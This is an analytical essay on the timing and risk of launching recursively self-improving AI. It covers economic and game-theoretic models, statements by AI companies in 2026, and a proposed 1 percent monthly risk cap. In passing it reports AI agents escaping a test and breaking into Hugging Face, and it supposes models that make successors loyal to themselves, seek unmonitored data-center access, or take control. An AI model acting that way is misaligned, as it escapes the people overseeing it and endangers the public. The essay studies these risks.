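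Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in a third of them. In his main case, the best level would also fall to zero if the money were only a fifth as effective as he assumes. The results are a strong reason to find out what safety research can achieve, but weaker support for any particular budget. They also don't show that a project may launch once it has spent the recommended amount, because the remaining risk could still be too high.

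### When waiting stops paying

Binder's 2021 model puts back the option that Jones leaves out. Each year of waiting exposes humanity to some other extinction risk, such as a nuclear or biological war, which a Friendly AI would remove. Binder's only aim is to maximize the chance that humanity survives and gets a Friendly AI. If h is the yearly risk from other causes and p is the chance that the launch fails, a launch after t years succeeds with probability

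e^(−h × t) × (1 − p)

Waiting helps as long as safety research raises 1 − p, the chance of a successful launch, by a larger proportion each year than the other dangers take away. If the launch risk p falls at a steady rate k, the two effects balance when

p = h ÷ (h + k)

This is nearly the same as the formula in Bostrom's 2026 timing model, except that Binder uses the rate at which humanity as a whole might die out instead of the rate at which individual people die. The table applies both formulas to a launch risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

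| What waiting costs | Yearly rate | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths, if success would end them | 2.5% | 19% | 5 months |
| High extinction risk from other causes | 1% | 9% | 8 years |
| Moderate extinction risk from other causes | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Very low extinction risk from other causes | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 94 years |

Changing whose deaths count lowers the acceptable launch risk from 19 percent to 9 percent or much less, for the same AI and the same safety research. Even people who agree that only humanity's survival matters can differ by a factor of thousands on the acceptable risk, if one thinks the world is very dangerous without AI and the other thinks it is fairly safe. Yudkowsky misjudged that danger in 1999, when he expected a nanotechnology war within 16 years.

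The formula also implies that launching a superintelligence at some point is always better than never launching one, if the other dangers never fall to zero and only a superintelligence can remove them, because humanity would otherwise die out eventually. How soon to launch depends on whether safety research is still making progress. If p is stuck at 50 percent, Binder's rule favors launching at once, even when the other dangers are only one in a million a year. A team that followed the rule should be very sure that progress had stopped for good, since a single breakthrough in the next few thousand years would make waiting worthwhile.

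Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could do harm by making a launch just safe enough that a government fearing for its own survival would go ahead. The harm arises only if the government would otherwise have waited until a more careful project launched. If it was going to launch anyway, the technique makes everyone safer.

### Risk from time and risk from progress

The danger from other causes depends on which technologies exist, though Binder treats it as outside anyone's control. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which a society that stops advancing is perfectly safe. A world with nuclear weapons remains dangerous even if nobody invents anything new.

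They separate two sources of danger. State risk builds up the longer people live with a dangerous technology, because they have more chances to destroy themselves with it. Transition risk comes from progress, because each new technology may prove fatal when people first develop or use it. Slower progress adds state risk by keeping people at each stage for longer, and they still have to make the same transitions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to limits on AI companies.

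Suppose humanity must pass through ten stages of technology before it is safe. Each stage lasts ten years and carries a 0.1 percent yearly risk, and each transition adds a risk of 0.5 percent. The total risk is then about 14 percent. If humanity moves through the stages twice as fast, the total is about 10 percent, and if it moves half as fast, about 22 percent. If humanity stops at any stage, it faces the 0.1 percent yearly risk forever.

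In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a second reason why general technological progress can make humanity safer. People will give up more for safety as they get richer, which the rising value of life in Jones's model also implies. With faster growth, they therefore choose to reduce the danger sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

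Their argument concerns progress across all technologies together, and it gives much weaker support for launching a superintelligence quickly. The risk from such a launch is mostly a transition risk, and its size depends on how much people understand beforehand. In the example above, if doubling the speed also doubles the danger of each transition, the total risk returns to 14 percent and speed has no advantage. If it triples the danger, going faster raises the total risk. The argument also assumes that society spends its extra wealth on safety, which companies in a race may not do.

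### Do enormous stakes settle everything?

Many readers are suspicious of the argument from astronomical numbers of future people because it resembles one made by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. He argued that people should live as if God exists, because any chance of an infinite reward is worth more than any finite sacrifice. At 10 billion people per star, the supercluster could hold about 10^30 lives over a billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10^18 would then be worth a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. This seems to imply that the present generation should give up almost anything for even that reduction, and that nobody should ever use a technology with any chance of causing extinction.

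The last part doesn't follow, because doing without a technology can be dangerous too. If a vaccine program had a one in a billion chance of causing extinction but prevented a plague that had a one in a million chance of causing it, the argument would imply that we should run the program. The objection is much stronger for things that merely make life pleasant. If a new kind of phone added one chance in 10^18 of extinction and lowered no other risk, the argument would imply that we should reject it, however many people enjoyed it. In practice nobody could tell whether the phone raised the risk by that amount or lowered it, just as Ord and colleagues said about dropping a pencil. So the argument is useless for such decisions, but this doesn't show what is wrong with it.

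In Jones's second model, infinite quantities can determine whether a risk is worth taking before anyone has estimated the danger. If gamma is 1 or less, infinite consumption is infinitely good, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking to get it. If gamma is above 1, the future is endless and undiscounted, and the AI does not lengthen lives, no risk is worth taking. Jones finds the first result unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher gamma.

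The usual reply is that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to act without counting anyone unborn. Shulman and Thornley make this case for government policy in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. In their view, the argument from future generations "overshoots", since it would justify reducing risk even if people now alive had to make extreme sacrifices.

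This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only a Pascal-style argument could make AI risk worth attention. It is less useful to a donor or researcher whose own work might lower the risk by one in a billion. The total risk is large, but that reduction is tiny and hard to estimate, and Karnofsky was unwilling to rely on such figures. By contrast, the team that decides whether to launch could change the risk by several percentage points.

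The reply also gives little guidance on how safe the AI ultimately has to be. Suppose the builders have cut the risk of human extinction to two in a million and could halve it by waiting. On Bostrom's 2003 assumptions, removing one chance in a million is worth a delay of a thousand years. If only people now alive count, removing that chance prevents 8,000 expected deaths. About that many people die of ordinary causes every 70 minutes, so if a successful AI would end those deaths, the builders should wait little more than an hour.

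## AI companies in 2026 and the argument that a rival will do it anyway

In 2026 nobody is in a position to choose when to launch a superintelligence, though Bostrom, Jones and Binder write as if someone could. A few companies compete to build the most capable AI, and each decides how much of its research to hand over to AI systems and how quickly. The last step would be full recursive self-improvement, with no human help. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have not taken that step, and some of their staff fear it. Both companies keep going partly because they expect their rivals to do so.

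### How much AI research AI already does

By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's leaders have publicly said 90 percent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that this overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

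Claude does best when people set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

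The evidence on judgment is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher was about to take an unproductive path, and asked Claude what it would do next. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

OpenAI reports similarly uneven results. In *Research acceleration*, published in November, the company estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) points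 out that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. According to the same article, the researchers who handled the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

The work that people still do limits how much all this can speed up research. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast as before, and people do the other 20 percent at their old speed. A project then takes

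0.2 + (0.8 ÷ 10) = 0.28

of its former time, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI's share took no time at all, research could go only five times as fast. A company that wants to go faster still has to hand over the remaining human work, which is mostly choosing what to try and judging the results. Those are also the points at which people can notice a problem and stop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he sees a better than 60 percent chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

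### What the companies say about going on

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it wrote in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people need them to build defenses against other dangerous AI. He also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and says that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls the argument for training quickly circular. That argument can still be sound if someone else is about to build a dangerous AI, but then it depends on a forecast about rivals.

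Anthropic in effect replaced an absolute standard of safety with a relative one for the same reason. In February 2026 it dropped its promise never to train an AI unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026). The new policy commits the company to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

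By June, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It said verification would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic also argued that a pause by one company would mainly change which company is in front.

However, a company can briefly pause some of its work even if its rivals do not. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for about two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Computing power for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to work on other models. A limit on one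 model can therefore redirect research without slowing it much.

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. It doesn't call for a slowdown now or specify how much risk would be too much. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

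Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both signed the statement, and their companies endorsed it. Signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thought the statement too soft. It opens by saying that a dramatically better future is possible but not guaranteed. He replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or over 90 percent, and that engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge would have to close it at once.

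In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The safety researcher Joe Benton had left two weeks earlier, saying that AI companies were underinvesting in safety, as Singh reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). The resignations show that some people with inside knowledge no longer accept their employers' reasons for continuing, though they do not show how large the risk is.

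Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents might do once they became more capable. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His argument resembles Bostrom's advice to pause late and has the same weakness, which is that the system researchers study may already be dangerous.

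Amodei still opposes stopping. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build the AI. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But the builders face a particular level of risk at any given moment, even if later work could lower it. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risk "very small", but he doesn't say how small it has to be.

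Amodei also claims that Anthropic's existence makes the whole industry safer. He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and other companies then copy the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the race. In the formula for the relative standard, Anthropic lowers q, the risk from its rivals, but raises e, the extra risk from haste. Amodei thinks the company's record supports its strategy, but he gives no estimate of either effect.

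Häggström, who had criticized Bostrom's paper, compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that such a driver should stop the car, not just slow down.

### Researchers' estimates of the risk

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

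Some statements from 2026 sound more alarming but include no number to compare with the survey. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wrote in a comment reproduced by thezvi that the world is locked in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

Numerical estimates can change quickly. Kestin and Soares questioned 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and Kestin raised counterarguments. The median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, so its views are not typical. But a median that can move 20 points after an hour of discussion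 isn't a measurement like a component's failure rate.

The survey answers still show that researchers in the field do not consider the risk negligible. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over 50 years would be about 0.1 percent a year, ten times the highest yearly risk of death that British regulators normally tolerate for a member of the public. Even if the researchers overestimated the risk tenfold, it would still be at that limit.

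A company cannot decide from the survey answers whether to go ahead, because they concern the risk from AI in general and the company needs to know the risk of its own next step. For example, someone who puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 5 percent, and sees a 50 percent chance that people ever build an AI powerful enough to cause one, must think the risk is 10 percent if they do build it. The survey question also didn't cover how much safer another year of work would make the result, which a company needs to know to decide whether to wait.

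### When a rival's choice is a reason to start

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. Some AI safety researchers reject the comparison. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, worked out when it holds.

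He imagines two players, each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1 and gets nothing from the other's project. Each project also does expected damage r to both players. If the damage adds up, a player's payoffs are:

| | Rival starts | Rival does not start |
|---|---|---|
| Player starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Player does not start | −r | 0 |

In either column, starting changes the player's payoff by 1 − r, so a player who cares only about this payoff should start if r is below 1, whatever the rival does. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r. When r is below 1/2, this is more than the 0 each would get if neither started. When r is between 1/2 and 1, it is less, and the players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. At r = 3/4, for example, both start and each gets −1/2.

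If r is above 1, starting is a mistake even for a selfish player with a reckless rival, because a second project adds more damage than benefit. People who think the danger is this great, and that each project adds to the damage, cannot use a rival as a reason to start.

Conitzer then considers the opposite assumption, that the players share a single risk. Perhaps self-improving AI always ends in disaster, or perhaps it never does, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no danger:

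| | Rival starts | Rival does not start |
|---|---|---|
| Player starts | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Player does not start | −r | 0 |

If r is below 1, both players should start, and both benefit. If r is above 1, the game has two stable outcomes. In one, neither player starts and neither has a reason to change. In the other, both start, because a player who holds back when the rival will start anyway suffers the same damage without the benefit. When r is 3/2, a player whose rival starts loses 3/2 by holding back and only 1/2 by starting too.

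Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbors who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is flammable, one lit candle will burn all of it down. Either neighbor would sit in the dark if they lived alone, but if one lights candles regardless, the other might as well do the same. Conitzer finds it strange that neighbors would end up in this situation, since leaving the candles unlit is the natural starting point. His best explanation is that they used to burn tiny candles without harm, and carry on out of habit when the shop has only huge ones. AI companies have likewise grown used to everyone pushing ahead with weaker systems.

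He thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions. The next table adds a middle case, in which the second project does half as much extra damage as the first.

| Extra damage from a second project | Both start and benefit | Prisoner's Dilemma | Two stable outcomes | Neither should start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | r below 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | Never | Above 1 |
| Half as much | r below 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Above 2 |
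| None | r below 1 | Never | Above 1 | Never |

The argument that a rival will do it anyway matters only in the column with two stable outcomes. To the left of it, a selfish player would start even without a rival, and in the last column, starting isn't justified even if a rival has started. The argument therefore works only if you believe both that starting alone would be a bad bet and that a second project adds little to the danger.

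It also requires confidence about what the rival will do. If the risk is fully shared, starting is better only when

chance that the rival starts > 1 − (1 ÷ r)

If r is 3/2, a one-in-three chance that the rival will go ahead anyway is enough to justify starting. If r is 10, the player must be more than 90 percent sure that the rival will go ahead, and if r is 100, more than 99 percent sure. If a second project adds half as much damage as the first, the player needs to be 67 percent sure when r is 3/2. When r is 10, even certainty that the rival will go ahead would not justify starting.

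The value of r is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be relative to the benefit. If the probability is 5 percent and a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as the benefit is good, r is 1. Two people who agree on the probability can still be playing different games, because anyone who counts future generations will have a far higher r than a company that counts only its own losses. The rest of humanity also bears the damage but has no move in the game, so even an outcome that benefits both players may be bad for everyone else.

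The right remedy depends on the companies' incentives. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each company has a reason to break an agreement to hold back, so someone must be able to punish cheating. If mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, each company will hold back willingly as long as it can see that the others do. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did fits this second case, but its warning that a developer could gain by quietly continuing fits a Prisoner's Dilemma.

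Conitzer's game leaves out Legg's version of the argument, in which a safer company tries to build the first powerful AI before its rival does, because in the game starting does not stop the rival. The game also assumes a single moment of decision. Companies that gradually hand over research to AI may never face such a moment unless they agree on what counts as starting.

### Races between countries

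Governments face a similar choice, and the rival is usually China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei has argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

The best-known model of such races is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Precautions slow a team down, so a team that wants to win is tempted to drop some of them. Suppose full precautions would reduce a team's capability by one unit, and the leader is 0.2 units ahead of a rival that takes none. If the leader considers losing as bad as a catastrophe, it takes only a fifth of the full precautions, just enough to stay ahead. In the model, this leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. The risk is higher when teams know exactly how far along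 the others are.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes two assumptions and finds that selfish countries may prefer to stop. It allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race, and it has two countries each choose simply between racing and pausing. In the model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on expert surveys. A country that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, but is less likely to.

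Let K be how bad it is to lose control, compared with a safe victory worth 1. Let W be the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and L the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. The last quantity, B, measures how much racing improves a country's chances. If the rival pauses, a country should also pause when

K > (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

If the rival races, it should pause only when

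K > (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

B is 0.15 divided by the uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence. The table applies these formulas to several cases. The uncertainty is 0.1 except in the second row, where it is 0.2, and W is 1 except in the third row, where it is 0.7.

| Country's position | Pause if the rival pauses, when K is above | Pause even if the rival races, when K is above |
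|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, with more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level, with less to gain from winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Ahead by 0.2 | Always | 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two evenly matched countries will race if they consider losing control only as bad as victory is good. If they consider it five times as bad, they will pause if they trust each other, and at ten times as bad they will pause without any agreement. When one country is ahead and both consider losing control twice as bad as victory is good, the leader will pause and the other will race to catch up.

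The model may make pausing look more attractive than it is, because it assumes that a country that pauses and wins has no chance of losing control. If careful work would still leave a substantial risk, K would have to be higher before a pause made sense. Two of the paper's seven authors also have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the paper refutes the claim that self-interest always favors racing. Whether self-interest favors racing depends on how bad governments think losing control would be, and Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates.

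The first official reactions to Amodei's proposal support that. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is far short of a pause, but it could help each government learn what the other is doing.

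### What a working group wanted before anyone starts

In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The organizers put him in a group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and the group's leader wanted those conditions to be specific and achievable. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others were skeptical too, but after two sessions they had filled a spreadsheet with conditions, and they thought many of these would have to hold at the same time.

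Some conditions were fairly concrete, such as fixing weaknesses in computer systems that an AI could attack. Others were much harder to meet or check, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One, which Conitzer does not think was a joke, was a way to make sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

Conitzer believes the members disagreed because they had different futures in mind. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, which would break into systems and prove theorems more easily but act mainly through computers. For that future, better cybersecurity is a sensible condition. Others pictured an AI that builds factories and robots but still thinks in terms people can follow. A third possibility was an AI whose ideas are beyond human understanding. People could not give it useful guidance, just as a dog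 could not advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer does not know how anyone would show which of these to expect. Anthropic's June essay describes a milder future than most of them, in which drug trials, elections and other slow human processes would hold back the effects of even a self-improving AI.

The group also had trouble agreeing on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Even if people still have to approve each step, they may have less control than they seem to, because they might not understand what they are approving and might agree because the AI argues that the step is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labeled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people are unlikely to overrule a superhuman AI about its own successor.

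Many people at AI companies hope to solve this problem by having AI do the alignment research. Conitzer welcomes the help but doubts that people can hand over the whole job. Building the AI that takes over the research would be people's last alignment work, so they would have to get it right themselves. His first condition for starting is a clear way to think about what is likely to happen, which he says nobody has yet.

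## A proposed cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month

In August 2026, about a week after employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project released *How to pace the US frontier*. It sets out several rules the US government could impose on leading AI companies. The most ambitious would bar any company from running more than, for example, a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe in any month.

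### How the cap would work

Outside assessors would get the same access to a company as its employees and estimate the risk from its work over a set future period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company above the limit would have to make its work safer or slow down.

The group also considered simpler rules. The government could halt all improvement of the most capable models. It could require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. It could also forbid them to use any AI for AI research until nine months after its training ended. Officials could check whether companies follow these rules more easily than they could check a risk estimate, but the rules treat careful and reckless companies alike. Requiring fixed shares of computing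 power also gains most of its time early. The group thinks time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

A risk cap would give a company a reason to withdraw a model it caught trying to make its successor loyal to itself, and to choose a safer AI design that was ten times less efficient. The company could also move faster when the evidence of safety was strong. The group thinks a well-run cap would be the best of its proposals but expects the cap to need the most preparation.

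### Where the 1 percent comes from

The group derives its figure from an example and says it is highly uncertain about the inputs. In its example, three companies are racing, and 18 months pass between the first AI that can do all of a company's programming and the first that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. If the companies go at full speed, the chance that AI irreversibly takes control during that time is 75 percent. With the cap, the United States could lower that chance to about 40 percent and still stay ahead of China.

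The group gives only the result, roughly 1 percent a month, but the steps are easy to rebuild. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries the same risk r, and people keep control with a probability of 60 percent, then

(1 − r)^54 = 0.60

which gives an r of about 0.94 percent. At full speed, the same calculation gives about 2.5 percent.

But the cap is supposed to slow the companies down. If it stretched the 18 months to 30, there would be 90 company-months, and the limit would have to be about 0.57 percent to keep the total risk at 40 percent. The table shows the total risk if every company stays at exactly 1 percent a month.

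| Number of companies | Over 18 months | Over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 26% |
| 3 | 42% | 60% |
| 6 | 66% | 84% |

A monthly limit for each company does not limit the total risk. To keep the total from rising, the government would have to lower the limit whenever another company joined or the dangerous period grew longer. The group would set the highest monthly limit above 1 percent, because it expects the early months to be safer than the later ones.

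### The comparison with airliners

The AI Futures Project calls its own limit "enormously high" and compares it with the one in a billion per flight hour that the FAA allows for a catastrophic failure. A month has about 730 hours, so a 1 percent monthly risk is an hourly risk of

−ln(0.99) ÷ 730 ≈ 0.000014

or 1.4 in 100,000. That is about 14,000 times the FAA's figure.

This comparison is a little unfair to the AI companies, because the FAA's limit applies separately to each way an aircraft's systems could fail, while the cap covers all the ways a company could lose control of its AI. The officials who devised the FAA's limit allowed for 100 kinds of system failure. If all 100 were at the limit, the aircraft's total risk would be one in 10 million per hour, and the cap would be about 140 times as high.

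The difference in harm is much larger. If a takeover killed all eight billion people, a 1 percent risk would mean 80 million expected deaths per company per month, about 15 times the current number of monthly deaths from all causes. A takeover might instead leave people alive but permanently without power, so 80 million is the upper end.

### Safe enough, or as safe as a race allows

The group suggests setting the limit at whatever the United States could achieve alone if other countries did not regulate adequately. If China adopted similar rules, the United States could reciprocate, and if China sped up, the United States could relax the limit. The group estimates that China's developers are four to eight months behind. It thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. That would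 give the United States roughly a year to work on safety.

A limit derived this way becomes looser as the situation gets worse. If the lowest achievable total risk were 70 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would allow each company about 2.2 percent a month. British regulators also ask what is practicable, but they set a level of risk above which an operator normally has to stop. The AI Futures Project sets no such level for the three companies' combined risk.

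The cap would still be a real safety standard for an individual company, because it could stop a careless one. It doesn't show that the country should accept a total risk of 40 percent, which depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose that if American companies stopped, a Chinese project would go ahead with a 75 percent risk unless China stopped too. If c is the chance that China would stop, stopping is safer when

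(1 − c) × 75% < 40%

or when c is above about 47 percent. The group thinks China might follow an American example because it also wants AI to be safe, but it gives no probability.

The proposal defends the cap on the grounds that companies now have no limit at all. It adds that even 1 percent might be extremely hard to reach while AI is changing so fast. A company might need a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than anyone expected, and another for a model that tries to get unmonitored access to its data center. The assessors would have to trust the company to follow those plans.

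The group adds that racing might not keep the United States ahead, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from a foreign government's spies. China could steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. Experience with a national cap could also help in setting up an international one, which might provide years or even decades of extra time.

This is a good case for preferring the cap to no rule, but as Yudkowsky told Legg, having little time does not make the problem easier.

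### Can a government promise both a cap and a deadline?

If the United States has to stay ahead of China, companies must meet the cap without delaying development too long. Gan, an economist, modeled when a government could guarantee both the cap and the lead. In the model, companies divide their computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI system. The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example. No stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, so the 18 months of development can stretch to at most 30.

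If the three companies proceed at full speed, three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. Their combined hazard starts at about 0.5 percent a month and climbs until a single month at the final rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's ceiling of about 1.6 percent a month per company, or 4.9 percent combined, is somewhat looser than the AI Futures Project's. Gan chose it because, at the assumed productivity of safety research, slowing down enough to meet it takes exactly the 12 months available.

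Without any safety knowledge, the most advanced AI in the model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. This is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the work takes at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

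The same calculation works for other limits. If C is the combined monthly ceiling for three companies, the minimum time in months is

ln(2.82 ÷ C) ÷ 0.236

where 0.236 is the fastest monthly rate of learning in the model. The first row of the table is Gan's case, and the others apply the formula to stricter limits.

| Limit per company | Minimum months of safety research | Productivity needed to finish within 30 months, compared with Gan's assumption |
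|---|---|---|
| 1.6% a month | 17 | 57% |
| 1% a month | 19 | 64% |
| 0.1% a month | 29 | 97% |
| One in a billion per hour | 60 | 199% |

In the model, each halving of the risk takes the same amount of time, so reaching the aviation figure takes only about three times as long as reaching 1 percent a month. Research might well slow down after the easiest discoveries. If it did not, AI could meet the standard of an airliner's parts in five years or somewhat more. That is far longer than the United States could take alone, but an international agreement might provide enough time.

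These are minimum times, since companies also need computing power to develop the AI. Gan's workable plan starts with a year of only safety research. After that year, companies have four times as much computing power, so they can repeat the full-speed development with an eighth of it instead of half and put the rest into more safety research. The plan satisfies both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the total risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

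Customers would get no AI services from these companies for 30 months. Over five years they would lose 13 percent of the services' value, a fairly small share because the services are worth much more by the end. If safety research were as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of it at the start would be enough, and the five-year loss would be about 4 percent.

The total risk in the plan is only 8 percent because the combined hazard reaches Gan's ceiling only with the last and most capable AI model. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent. A monthly cap can also rule out a plan that would save a great many lives. In the risk model, if companies pause development for 12 months at the start and move the freed computing power to safety research, the total risk falls from 75 to 15 percent, but the hazard still exceeds the ceiling later.

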